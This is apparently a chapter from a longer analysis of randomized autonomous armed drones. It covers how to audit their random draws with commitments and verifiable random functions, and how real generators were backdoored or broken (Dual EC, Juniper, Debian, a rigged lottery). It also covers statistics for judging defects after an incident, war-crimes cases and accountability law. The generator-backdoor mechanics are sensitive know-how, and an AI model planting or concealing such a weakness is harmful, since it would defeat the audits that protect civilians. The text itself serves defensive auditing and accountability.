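Depositing a hash of the seed before the mission, as the previous section described, is a simple form of commitment. It hides the seed and binds the unit to it, because nobody can practically find another seed with the same hash. But it doesn't stop the unit from trying ten seeds before depositing one. To prevent that, Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing random values from several sources. For the drone, this could work as follows:

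1. The unit picks a long secret number u and deposits a commitment to it.
2. An outside office then picks its own random number v and sends it to the unit.
3. The drone uses H(u, v, mission number) as its seed.
4. If there is an inquiry, the unit reveals u, and investigators check it against the commitment and recalculate the draw.

The unit can't control the result because it has to fix u before it sees v, and the office can't because it doesn't know u. An enemy who intercepts v learns nothing useful. The unit could still cancel missions until it got the route it wanted, so the office should record every number it sends and ask about each one the unit doesn't use.

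A unit could also refuse to reveal u, or say it has lost u. The inquiry would then know something was wrong, but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the unit and assume the worst about the missing information. For a weapon, it would be safer to also deposit an encrypted copy of u in advance.

The drone's owners could use similar methods to prove facts about a secret policy. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to the US visa lottery, which awards about 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. The State Department's software used random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun the lottery and get the same result. The department also couldn't publish the inputs, because it had to protect applicants' privacy. Under the proposed design,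 it would commit to the software and the applications, generate the random numbers from a recorded seed, and prove that the software, applications and seed produced the announced result.

The drone's owners could likewise prove to an outside body that a draw came from an approved mixture, one that gives route C a probability of at most 0.2, without revealing the exact probabilities. Such proofs can be inefficient for large programs, but choosing among three routes takes very little calculation. Proving that the crowd detector processed its images correctly would take far more calculation.

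### Revealing one draw without the others

Revealing u exposes every draw that depended on it. A verifiable random function avoids this. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues describe it in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* as similar to a hash function, except that only the holder of a secret key can calculate the result, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Suppose investigators are looking into an accident on mission 212. The base enters "route, mission 212" and its secret key, and the function returns a random-looking number and a proof. The investigators use the public key to confirm that this is the correct number for mission 212, then check which route it selects. They learn nothing useful about mission 213. The base can prove only one number for each input, so it can't search for a better one after the accident.

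The base could still search for a convenient secret key before the first mission. Adding the outside office's number to each input prevents this, as long as the base has already published its public key. Goldberg and colleagues also warn that the results may be predictable if the keys are generated with bad randomness. In one of their two designs, dishonestly chosen keys can undermine the guarantee that only one number can be proved for each input. A buyer who doesn't fully trust the key's owner should choose the elliptic-curve design, which keeps that guarantee.

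Neither a commitment nor a verifiable random function shows what the drone did with the number, so investigators still need the log.

### How real generators have failed

The best-known case is Dual EC DRBG, one of four generators that NIST standardized in 2006. It works with points on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. Dual EC has two public points, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Each step produces an output and the next secret number:

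- The output is most of the first coordinate of sQ.
- The next secret number is the first coordinate of sP.

Someone who chose the points so that P = dQ and kept d can multiply the output point sQ by d. Because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result gives the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. The generator leaves out two of the coordinate's 32 bytes, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

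*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces the points to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. In 2004 Don Johnson, who presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, told a NIST employee that the NSA had blocked another way of generating Q, which would have made the secret number d much harder to know. Two Microsoft researchers publicly described the possible back door in 2007, but NIST kept the generator because it had no evidence that anyone had d. NIST did not tell users to stop using the generator until after press reports in 2013 based on leaked NSA documents. A weapons buyer should therefore require every constant in a generator to come from a public procedure that anyone can repeat.

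In 2008 the network equipment company Juniper added Dual EC to its firewalls, with its own Q. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that someone had secretly replaced Juniper's Q in 2012. Whoever knew the matching d could read some of the private traffic through the firewalls. Juniper disclosed the change in December 2015. The firewalls were supposed to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error that a certification laboratory had missed kept it from running. The 2008 release also lengthened the random numbers that the firewalls sent openly from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an attacker enough output for the attack. For the drone, the lesson is to use separate generators for the radio and the route, and to check that each safeguard runs.

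The Debian flaw of 2008 arose by accident two years earlier, when a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code that fed unpredictable data into an encryption library's generator. After that, the seed varied only with the number that the computer assigned to each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. If the drone had so few seeds, an enemy who saw about fifteen routes could usually identify the seed in use. The flaw shows that a sound algorithm does not protect a system if the seed has too few possible values, and that a small software update can cause this problem.

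In 2015, a jury convicted a lottery insider, Eddie Tipton, of fraud over a Hot Lotto jackpot. He was security director of an Iowa-based lottery association whose random number generators were used by 37 US states and territories, according to Fortune (2015). Prosecutors suggested at the trial that he had installed a program that rigged the draw and then deleted itself. Daily Herald's *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017) reports that this theory may have been wrong. Investigators later recovered a machine in Wisconsin and found code that someone had installed after a security firm's audit. On three days a year, the code switched to an algorithm that Tipton knew, according to an investigator's affidavit described in ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*.

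An audit of the drone's software is therefore worth little unless someone checks before each flight that the same software is still installed. Records also have to last. Iowa's supreme court dismissed the charge of tampering with lottery equipment in 2017 because the three-year deadline for bringing it had passed.

### Why output tests can't find a planted weakness

Testers can find accidental flaws in a generator by running it many times and looking for bias, patterns or repetition. Checkoway and colleagues note that observational testing caught the Debian flaw. Because that flaw left only 32,768 possible seeds, a tester who restarted the drone just over 200 times would have an even chance of seeing the same sequence twice.

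A planted weakness can pass every such test. If a contractor builds the drone's generator from a strong cipher but keeps a copy of the key, the numbers are the same as they would be without the copy, so no amount of output can reveal that the copy exists. Likewise, Checkoway and colleagues found that changing Juniper's Q left the output indistinguishable from before. The Hot Lotto code would have been hard to catch because a test on a randomly chosen day had less than a 1% chance of activating it.

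Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues prove in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* that a generator can be predictable to its maker while looking random to everyone else. They also examine hashing the output as a remedy. If the maker knows in advance which hash function the buyer will use, the maker can design a generator that still leaks its state, a bit at a time. The remedy works if the buyer includes in the hash a random value that the maker did not know when designing the generator. Ball, Dodis and Goldin study in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* how to combine several suspect generators so that their back doors become useless.

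The drone's buyer should therefore create the keys itself, after the contractor has delivered the final software, and mix its own secret value into the output. It also needs people to read the code and trace where each random number comes from. The buyer must still count draws to check that the drone picks C 20% of the time, but it can't learn from those counts who else knows when C is coming.

### What an enemy can learn by watching

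Keeping the seed secret doesn't hide the route probabilities. After watching 100 flights, an enemy can estimate the drone's 50% probability of taking route A to within about ten percentage points, and has almost a 99% chance of having seen A more often than any other route. The enemy can then put its ambush team on A. If designers have removed route C, which passes over crowds, the enemy can also notice that the drone never uses it.

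The buyer's requirements already assume that the enemy knows the probabilities. Keeping them secret could delay the enemy, and changing the mixture within its approved range would force the enemy to start watching again. But if a drone is safe only while its probabilities are secret, it will become less safe with every flight the enemy sees.

An operator can reasonably withhold only some information about random behavior from an inquiry. Current keys and future draws should stay secret, since revealing them would let an enemy set an ambush. Secrecy is harder to justify for the probabilities behind a past flight if the enemy has already watched a hundred others and can estimate them. An operator who refuses to give these probabilities even to investigators with security clearance may be doing so mainly to avoid scrutiny of the flight.

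## Telling an unlucky draw from a defect after an incident

On mission 212, the armed drone draws route C, passes over a crowded market and injures someone. Its operators call this bad luck, because only one in a hundred flights over a crowd on that route harms anybody. They may be right, but a badly chosen distribution, a damaged sensor or a rigged draw could have led to the same injury.

### Six possible explanations

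| Explanation | Example for the drone | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare outcome of a sound distribution | The odds were acceptable and the flight went badly | Everything matches the certificate, including the risk over crowds |
| Distribution too dangerous in that situation | Route C had a probability of 0.2 over crowds and should have had zero | The decision replays exactly, but the risk is higher than anyone should accept |
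| Faulty unit | One drone's camera misreads crowds | Other drones decide differently on the same inputs |
| Broken or manipulated generator | Someone tried seeds until one gave route C | The draw doesn't match the deposited seed, or C comes up too often |
| Conditions outside the approved ones | The drone flew over an untested festival | The log shows a place, time or threat that the certificate excludes |
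| Human error | A technician loaded the wrong probability file | File hashes or operator commands don't match the procedures |

Several explanations can be true at once. If a technician loaded a file that gave route C a probability of 0.6, the drone still had to draw C before it could hurt anyone there. Showing that the draw was unlucky therefore doesn't rule out the other explanations. The cause also determines what the operators should do next. They can repair one faulty drone, but if the distribution itself is dangerous, they should ground all twenty until designers change it.

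### Replaying and redrawing the decision

With a good log, an inquiry could proceed as follows:

1. Investigators replay the decision on the recorded inputs and compare every probability with the log. A mismatch has the same possible causes as in testing, and may also point to a faulty unit.
2. They confirm the draw by recomputing the random number and checking the seed against the commitment that the unit deposited before the mission. They also check whether the unit canceled earlier missions until it got route C.
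3. They redraw thousands of times from the same recorded state, changing only the seed, and simulate the flight that follows each draw.
4. They compare the share of harmful flights with the approved figure for that situation.
5. They examine the record of the whole fleet.

In 10,000 redraws, the drone picks route C about 2,000 times, and about 20 of those flights harm someone. The estimated risk is 0.002 per redraw, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0012 to 0.0031. At the average rate of 0.0001, investigators would have expected one harmful flight. Although the fleet met its average limit, this suggests a design defect, because the risk comes from the probabilities that designers gave every drone.

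Whether the design was defective depends on what officials approved. If the certificate gave 0.002 as the risk over crowds, the drone behaved as officials had accepted it might, and the inquiry has to ask whether they should have accepted that risk. If the certificate gave only the average risk, officials exposed the crowd to twenty times the figure they had seen.

Investigators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of simulated flights if they force the system to draw route C every time, as testers do. About 100 of the 10,000 flights should then be harmful. Investigators multiply the share of harmful flights by the separately measured probability of drawing C. The standard error falls from about 22% of the estimate to about 10%.

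The estimated risk also depends on what investigators hold fixed. If the simulator repeats the same gust of wind with the same people in the same places, every flight on route C injures someone and the estimate is 0.2. That figure relies on hindsight, since nobody knew about the gust beforehand. If investigators vary the place and hour as well, the estimate returns to 0.0001, because most of the simulated missions have no crowd. They should hold fixed only what the drone and its commander knew, or could have known, just before the draw. Operators will prefer to vary more and victims' lawyers to vary less, so the certificate should specify what to hold fixed before any accident happens.

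Redrawing also repeats any error in the simulator, especially if testers used the same one to certify the drone. Investigators should first check that the simulator reproduces the recorded flight, including how close the drone came to the crowd.

Suppose the fleet has flown 10,000 missions, 500 of them over crowds. Under the approved probabilities, about 100 of those 500 should have used route C. Chance alone would push that number above 120 only about 1% of the time, so a count of 180 would mean the drones were not using the approved probabilities. Counts of harm are weaker evidence. A sound fleet would be expected to cause harm on one mission, but it would cause harm on three or more about 8% of the time. If there were three harmful missions and the same drone flew them all, though, investigators should take it apart, because the chance of that coincidence is one in 400 if all the drones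 flew equally often.

### How much one accident proves

Bayes' rule shows how far an accident should change an investigator's mind:

odds of a defect afterward = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence with a defect ÷ chance of the evidence without one)

Suppose there is a 5% chance, before any accident, that a defect gives the drone a true harm rate of 0.01 per use. Otherwise the rate is the approved 0.0001. The 5% is called the prior. One of the drone's first 100 uses then harms someone. At a harm rate of p, the chance of exactly one harmful use in 100 is

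100 × p × (1 − p)^99

The probability that exactly one of 100 uses causes harm is 0.370 with the defect and 0.0099 without it, so this outcome is about 37 times as likely if the drone is defective. The odds of a defect before the incident were 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 37 gives odds of about 1.97, which is a probability of 66%. If one of the next 100 uses also causes harm, the odds rise to about 73, or a probability of 99%. If those 100 uses are harmless instead, the probability falls to 42%, and after about 360 harmless uses in total it is back to 5%.

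Investigators using this calculation can wrongly blame a sound drone if they compare its record with the average harm rate instead of the rate for the kind of missions it flew. If its unit is based near a city and all 100 missions were over crowds, a sound drone would have a harm rate of 0.002, and one accident would raise the probability of a defect only to 11%. Small defects are also hard to detect this way. If a defect tripled the average rate to 0.0003, one harmful use in 100 would raise the probability of a defect from 5% to 13%.

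### Choosing the prior

After a single accident, the answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior probability of a defect | After one harm in 100 uses | After a second in the next 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 58% |
| 1% | 27% | 93% |
| 5% | 66% | 99% |
| 20% | 90% | 99.7% |

A manufacturer will argue for the top row and a victim's lawyer for the bottom one. Test results can narrow their disagreement. If an official considers a defect as likely as not before testing, and the drone then completes 299 representative missions without harm, the probability of a defect falls to about 5%. Records of how many similar weapons turned out to have serious defects after approval can also help, if they exist.

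Certifiers should write the prior into the certificate, so that nobody can choose it after an accident to get a preferred answer. An inquiry can also report its result for several priors. It doesn't need to be nearly certain of a defect before it acts. A 27% chance of one may be enough to ground the drones for a week, if flying them would risk another injury.

### Which flights to count

Investigators can change the result by choosing when to start counting. With the 5% prior, one harmful use in the last ten gives an 83% probability of a defect, while one in the last 500 gives less than 4%. They should start counting from the drone's first mission, or from the first mission after the last change to its software or probabilities.

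Investigators also picked this drone because it had hurt someone. Suppose each of the fleet's twenty drones has flown 100 missions and the other nineteen have harmed nobody. A defect shared by the whole fleet would have caused about twenty harmful missions by now, so investigators can practically rule it out. The probability that only this drone is faulty could still be 66%, but only if 5% is a reasonable prior for each drone separately. That prior implies about one faulty drone in twenty, which fits the record.

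The count may also be incomplete. The fleet will seem safer than it is if people report injuries near a road but nobody visits a remote valley, and more dangerous than it is if investigators study only places where someone has reported harm. The second problem also affected the surveys of M85 bomblets in Lebanon.

### The 200-meter standard in Gotovina

Courts have had to tell error from intent with much poorer records. In August 1995, Croatian forces under General Ante Gotovina shelled Knin and three other towns held by Croatian Serbs. Trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) treated every shell that landed within 200 meters of a military target as aimed at that target, and every shell that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. They convicted Gotovina in 2011.

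The appeals judges found unanimously that no evidence supported the 200-meter figure, as ICTY (2012) records. Three witnesses had discussed accuracy:

- A Dutch artillery expert described a shell fired from 14.5 km. Variations in the gun and shell could shift its impact by up to 55 meters, and external factors such as wind could shift it by 18 to 60 meters each.
- Gotovina's own artillery chief put the error of a 130-millimeter gun, fired from 26 km, at 70 to 75 meters in distance.
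- A UN officer with long artillery experience considered a first shot within 400 meters acceptable.

The trial judges never explained how they got from this testimony to 200 meters. They applied the figure to all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by as much as 8 km. They also applied it to rockets, which scatter more widely than shells fired from guns.

The appeals judges then split three to two over the consequences. Without an established range of error, the majority could not rule out that gunners had aimed every shell at a lawful target. Moving military vehicles might explain even the most distant impacts in Knin. The prosecution had the burden of proof, so the majority acquitted Gotovina.

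Twelve military experts objected that only 4% of the shells had missed military targets by the judges' own standard, according to SENSE Centar. By a rough calculation, if the guns had a circular error probable of 93 meters, about 4% of shells would land more than 200 meters from the aim point even if gunners aimed all of them at lawful targets. At 60 meters, only one shell in about 2,200 would. Without the missing accuracy figure, the 4% could therefore be normal scatter or strong evidence against the gunners. The judges had also established exact impact points for only some of the shells. If craters in residential streets were easier to find than craters inside barracks, the true share was lower than 4%.

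A few distant impacts could be better evidence than many just beyond the cutoff. The prosecution argued that some shells had landed 700 to 800 meters from any identified target. Ordinary scatter would almost never carry a shell that far at either level of accuracy, although a wrong setting, a faulty shell or an unrecorded moving target could explain such an impact.

Unlike these judges, the drone's investigators wouldn't have to invent a standard after an accident, because the drone's certificate already states the approved distribution.

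### The mortar shell at Markale

On February 5, 1994, a mortar shell exploded in the Markale market in Sarajevo, killing about 60 people and injuring more than 100. The explosion became part of the case against General Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around the city. Judges had to decide which side had fired the shell and what its crew had aimed at.

To find the shell's origin, experts worked backward from the crater. A shell that falls steeply usually comes from nearby. Both armies' front lines lay in the same direction, the Bosnian government's 2,300 meters from the market and the Serbs' 2,600 meters. A UN report put the origin between 300 and 5,551 meters away and concluded that either side could have fired. Most experts estimated an angle of descent between 53 and 65 degrees, but one UN officer calculated 67 to 73. The trial judges accepted a maximum of 65 degrees.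 That angle and the speed implied by the crater put the mortar at least 3,600 meters away, behind Serb lines. The trial judges didn't clearly explain why they had rejected the officer's higher estimate, but the appeals judges found the result reasonable in ICTY (2006), partly because nobody knew how the officer had reached that estimate.

Galić's lawyers also argued that nobody could have aimed at the market, because hitting so small a target from more than 2,600 meters would have been "extremely lucky". A UN witness agreed that the market was a difficult target but testified that an experienced crew could get within 200 or 300 meters with its first shot. The nearest military target was 300 meters from the market. The appeals judges concluded that the trial judges had been wrong to find that the crew had aimed at the market itself but right to find that it had aimed at civilians, because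 any target within that distance of the market lay in a civilian area.

This argument is weak if it rests on scatter alone. A crew that often misses by 200 to 300 meters could have fired at the military target and hit the market by mistake. The tribunal's findings about many other attacks on civilians in Sarajevo make the conclusion more convincing.

Sniping cases raised the same problem. In the trial judgment, the ICTY majority rejected the idea that a stray bullet had traveled about 900 meters along a narrow gap between houses and hit a three-year-old girl. Any one stray bullet was very unlikely to do that, but over many months of fighting, stray bullets were almost bound to hit somebody, and the court looked only at bullets that had hit someone.

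Judges need evidence that would be unlikely in an accident even after allowing for this selection. There was more such evidence in the case of a nine-year-old girl shot from about 1,100 meters away. No soldiers or military equipment were near her, and someone later fired from the same direction at the car taking her to the hospital. The Case Matrix Network lists similar evidence for ruling out a stray bullet, including the absence of fighting in the area at the time.

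### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The Patriot's software classifies objects on its radar by fixed rules, not at random. It classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Bad luck was a plausible explanation. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, noted that coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units. This created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could happen. But the board also found that the radio system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Patriot's largely automatic mode suited heavy missile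 attacks, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile the batteries engaged.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts the same accidents per engagement instead of per flight. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. Both rates are correct, but they are useful to different people. A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, which was about one in 20,000, while a commander deciding whether to let a battery fire automatically needs to know what share of its engagements are against friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, but even 2% would be too high to dismiss as bad luck.

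At the time, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* argued that a broken transponder, the device that answers identification signals, could explain one incident but probably not three. That is a sound argument against independent accidents, but a weakness shared by many transponders could also cause repeated incidents without any fault in the Patriot. Also, in one of the three incidents an American aircraft had fired on a Patriot battery, so broken transponders could explain only the other two.

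Two inquiries into the Tornado's loss accepted much the same facts but drew different lessons. The American investigation blamed a failure in the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defense and without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed its rules, but it asked why a single transponder fault had been enough to destroy the aircraft. Its findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and the contributing factors included:

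- criteria for radar-homing missiles that covered weapons from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq
- rules of engagement that didn't prevent the mistake
- training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system
- missing codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft
- communications equipment that was still on its way from the United States

The British investigators also considered what would have happened if the crew had waited. The Tornado's flight path would have changed, and the software would probably have reclassified it. This analysis resembles a redraw because it tests whether a small change in circumstances would have prevented the deaths.

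The strongest evidence of a defect came from operational tests before the war. According to Hawley, several had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers hadn't fully fixed the problem and operators' training didn't cover it. A failure that testers have already seen is a known hazard, even if it is unlikely. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, which is a good reason to decide before the drone flies what it must log.

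### Who has to prove that it was bad luck

Operators could always blame an accident on an unlucky draw. On any mission, the drone can take any action with a nonzero probability, so no single accident contradicts its certificate. Proving a defect by waiting for more accidents would mean letting civilians get hurt first.

Counting accidents is also a weak test. Suppose a regulator suspends the fleet after four harmful missions in 10,000, when a sound fleet would average one. The rule would wrongly suspend a sound fleet about 2% of the time, but it would catch a fleet three times as dangerous only 35% of the time. Counting how often a drone draws each route is much faster. If a fault raised the probability of route C from 0.2 to 0.6, the drone would fly that route on about 18 of its first 30 missions instead of six, probably long before it hurt anyone.

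Counting draws can't reveal a distribution that was too dangerous from the start, so operators should also have to prove that an accident was bad luck. The burden should fall on them because they chose to make the drone act at random and they hold the log, the keys and the software. They would have to show that the decision replays correctly, that nobody manipulated the draw, that repeated draws for the same situation stay within its approved risk, and that the fleet's record is consistent with bad luck. If they couldn't, the inquiry would presume a defect and the drones would stay grounded.

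The inquiry into the February 28, 2026, strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, shows how little outsiders can learn while the operator controls the evidence. The strike, which killed about 120 children, was not a case of random behavior. The US military began investigating in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's (2026) *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

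*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review had identified three contributing factors: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on an AI system made by Palantir. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the findings would stay unpublished until after the November 3 elections. They were still unpublished on November 26. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that AI-supported systems in the war had largely performed as programmed. Both accounts could be true, since a system can work as programmed on outdated data, but outsiders can't check either one without the record.

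If operators bear the burden of proof, they might be unable to prove that a sound one-way weapon was sound, because it destroys much of its record when it hits. They could still produce the draws made before launch and the record of the other weapons. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt, as it had to in Gotovina. A missing log may therefore justify grounding a fleet or compensating a victim, but it isn't enough to convict a commander.

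## Who is responsible for harm drawn from an approved distribution

Suppose the inquiry into mission 212 finds that the injury in the market was bad luck. The drone used the approved probabilities, nobody tampered with the draw, and the risk was the 0.002 that officials had accepted for flights over crowds. The drone's owners could then argue as follows:

1. No person chose the outcome, because software drew route C.
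2. The drone is a machine, so nobody can blame it.
3. Officials approved only a set of odds, and the odds were acceptable.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for the injury.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) makes a similar, well-known argument that people can't fairly hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a learning machine does, because neither can predict it. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

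In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies this reasoning to weapons. In his example, an intelligent aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, for reasons of its own. Its programmers may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and the more it learns from experience, the less they control it. The commander didn't control its choice either. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, since a war can be just only if people can hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.

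The armed drone's owners can't predict its next route, but they know which routes are possible and how likely each one is, so neither argument covers the drone. Sparrow also writes that "mere randomness provides no support for a claim to autonomy". He compares using a weapon that is only unpredictable to firing long-range artillery. The commander accepts the risk of stray shells when giving the order, and remains responsible for the people they kill. A learned policy that nobody has measured is closer to Matthias's case, but the people who fielded it without measuring it are at fault.

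Sparrow's objection to antipersonnel mines also applies to some randomized weapons. When a mine kills a civilian, nobody has taken responsibility for deciding who dies, and Sparrow considers this profoundly disrespectful. If a drone picks at random between two depots, and an officer has checked both and would be willing to order an attack on either, that officer has taken responsibility for both. But if the drone picks from a list of thousands of possible targets that no person has read, nobody has taken responsibility for them.

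Others deny that even intelligent weapons create a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility among people. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, finds it incoherent to suppose that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Kevin Jon Heller points out that soldiers already make honest mistakes, and missiles already malfunction, without anyone committing a crime, so a gap would matter only if autonomous weapons made it larger.

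In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo (2025) replies to Heller that a long record of failing to hold people accountable is no reason to accept more such failures. Heller's comparison also fits the drone poorly, because mission 212 involved no mistake or malfunction and the drone did what its owners had approved.

### Choosing the odds

The owners' first premise is true but proves little. Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger doesn't choose whether the gun goes off, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. People are responsible for the risks they impose on others, and the drone's designers and commanders chose to impose this one. The second premise is also true, but it rules out blaming only the drone.

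The argument therefore depends on whether the odds were acceptable. Official approval can't establish that they were, because approving them may have been the mistake. If the enemy had only one ambush team, sending the drone over crowds on route C gained nothing, and even a 0.002 risk was unjustified. If the odds were acceptable, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody does when a careful driver hits a child who runs into the road. The drone's owners may still be responsible for explaining what happened, helping the victim and changing the policy, even if nobody did anything wrong.

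In practice, blame can disappear because so many people share in the approval. The certifier relied on test results, the commander relied on the certificate, and the operator followed orders. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe air strikes after which each participant can believe that somebody else was at fault. Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bo notes that people still blamed pilots for accidents as automated systems took over more of the flying.

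An armed force could prevent both problems by naming one official responsible for each number in the certificate. For the drone, one person would be responsible for the 0.2 probability of route C, another for the estimated 0.01 risk on that route, and a third for the forecast that 5% of missions would be over crowds. A senior officer would be responsible for combining the numbers and accepting the result. If a number later turned out to be wrong, investigators would know whose reasons to examine.

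### Whether the result of a draw should affect blame

Suppose two officers with the same information each approve a drone mission over a crowd. One drone draws route C and injures someone, while the other draws route A and returns safely.

Thomas Nagel's 1979 essay "Moral Luck" discusses a truck driver who hasn't had the brakes checked and runs over a child. If no child had been in the road, the driver would have been just as careless, but people would blame the driver much less. Most people believe it is wrong to judge others for things beyond their control, yet they do so all the time. Nagel finds no satisfactory way to reconcile this belief with the practice.

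Bernard Williams observed that even a driver who kills a child through no fault of their own feels a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't. This suggests a partial answer for the two officers. The injury changes what the first officer owes the victim, but it doesn't make that officer's decision worse than the second officer's.

A harmful result can also be evidence of a fault. A driver who hits someone is more likely than average to have been careless, and a drone that injures someone is more likely than average to be defective. Investigators therefore have good reason to look harder at the first officer's mission until they have replayed the decision and found that it was the same as the second officer's.

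Courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the only difference is that one bullet missed. In "The Punishment that Leaves Something to Chance" (1989), David Lewis imagines a court that instead makes everyone guilty of an attempt draw lots, and punishes only the losers severely. That might be just, since equally guilty people would face an equal risk. Lewis suggests that existing law is already such a lottery, with the success of the crime as the draw, but he remains unsure whether it is just.

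Now suppose that approving route C over crowds was wrong, and that many officers each approved 100 such missions. About 18% of the officers would have approved at least one mission that caused harm. Punishing only those officers would be a lottery in Lewis's sense. It would also be a weak deterrent, because each approval would carry only a one-in-500 chance of punishment. Courts often have to rely on results because they know little about how a decision was made, but here the drone's log and approval forms record how it was made. The armed force could review a random sample of approvals, including those that led to no harm, and discipline officers for what they decided.

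### Intent and knowledge in the Rome Statute

Criminal liability requires more than a bad decision. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023) traces how the court has interpreted those words. In the Lubanga case in 2007, pretrial judges included people who see that a crime may result and accept that possibility, a state of mind called dolus eventualis. In the Bemba case in 2009, pretrial judges rejected this and required "virtual certainty", which is now the court's leading view. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that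 the court kept to the strict standard in the Katanga case. Most commentators agree with the strict standard, though a minority would still include some conscious risk-taking.

An officer who approves a 0.002 risk of killing civilians is far from virtually certain that they will die, and so is one who approves a one-in-two risk without wanting that result.

Low odds don't protect an officer who wants the harm to happen. According to Greipl, most scholars hold that a person who means to cause a result has intent even if they think they will probably fail. An officer who wants a hospital destroyed, and secretly gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the drone's target, would therefore intend to attack it. Intent also doesn't require the officer to foresee every detail, such as a direction of approach that the drone picks at random.

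Intent is harder to determine when an officer adds the hospital only to make the drone less predictable and hopes that the drone never picks it. One could call this risk-taking, since an attack is unlikely. But the officer has told the drone to attack the hospital whenever the random number falls within a certain range. This resembles an order to attack the hospital if it rains, and an officer who gives that order intends an attack if it rains. A prosecutor could argue on this basis that people intend every action to which they knowingly give a nonzero probability, however small. No court appears to have decided the point. The argument would not make the injury in the market intentional, because the officer intended the flight on route C but not the injury.

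Knowing that civilians will be hurt is also not a crime in itself. The relevant war crimes are directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that civilian harm would be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander who is certain that bombing a depot will kill one civilian may still be acting lawfully. The flight to the patrol area may not count as an attack.

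### Recklessness

Additional Protocol I uses a different word, making certain attacks grave breaches if someone commits them "wilfully" and they cause death or serious injury. In 2003 the trial judges in General Galić's case held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, while negligence means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

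In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that the ICC's crime of attacking civilians should cover some risk-taking, which would better reflect the guilt of a person who launches an AI-supported attack knowing that it may kill civilians. But Bo also warns that even this lower standard would usually not be met, because autonomous systems change what the people who work with them can know and foresee.

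Proving that an officer knew the risk should be easier when a randomized drone has a good certificate. An officer who has signed a form giving the risk over crowds as 0.002 can't deny knowing about it, so the dispute would be about whether the risk was justified. Where the law punishes recklessness, better information makes a careless officer easier to convict. This could tempt officers to avoid reading certificates, but requiring them to sign for each figure would remove most of that temptation.

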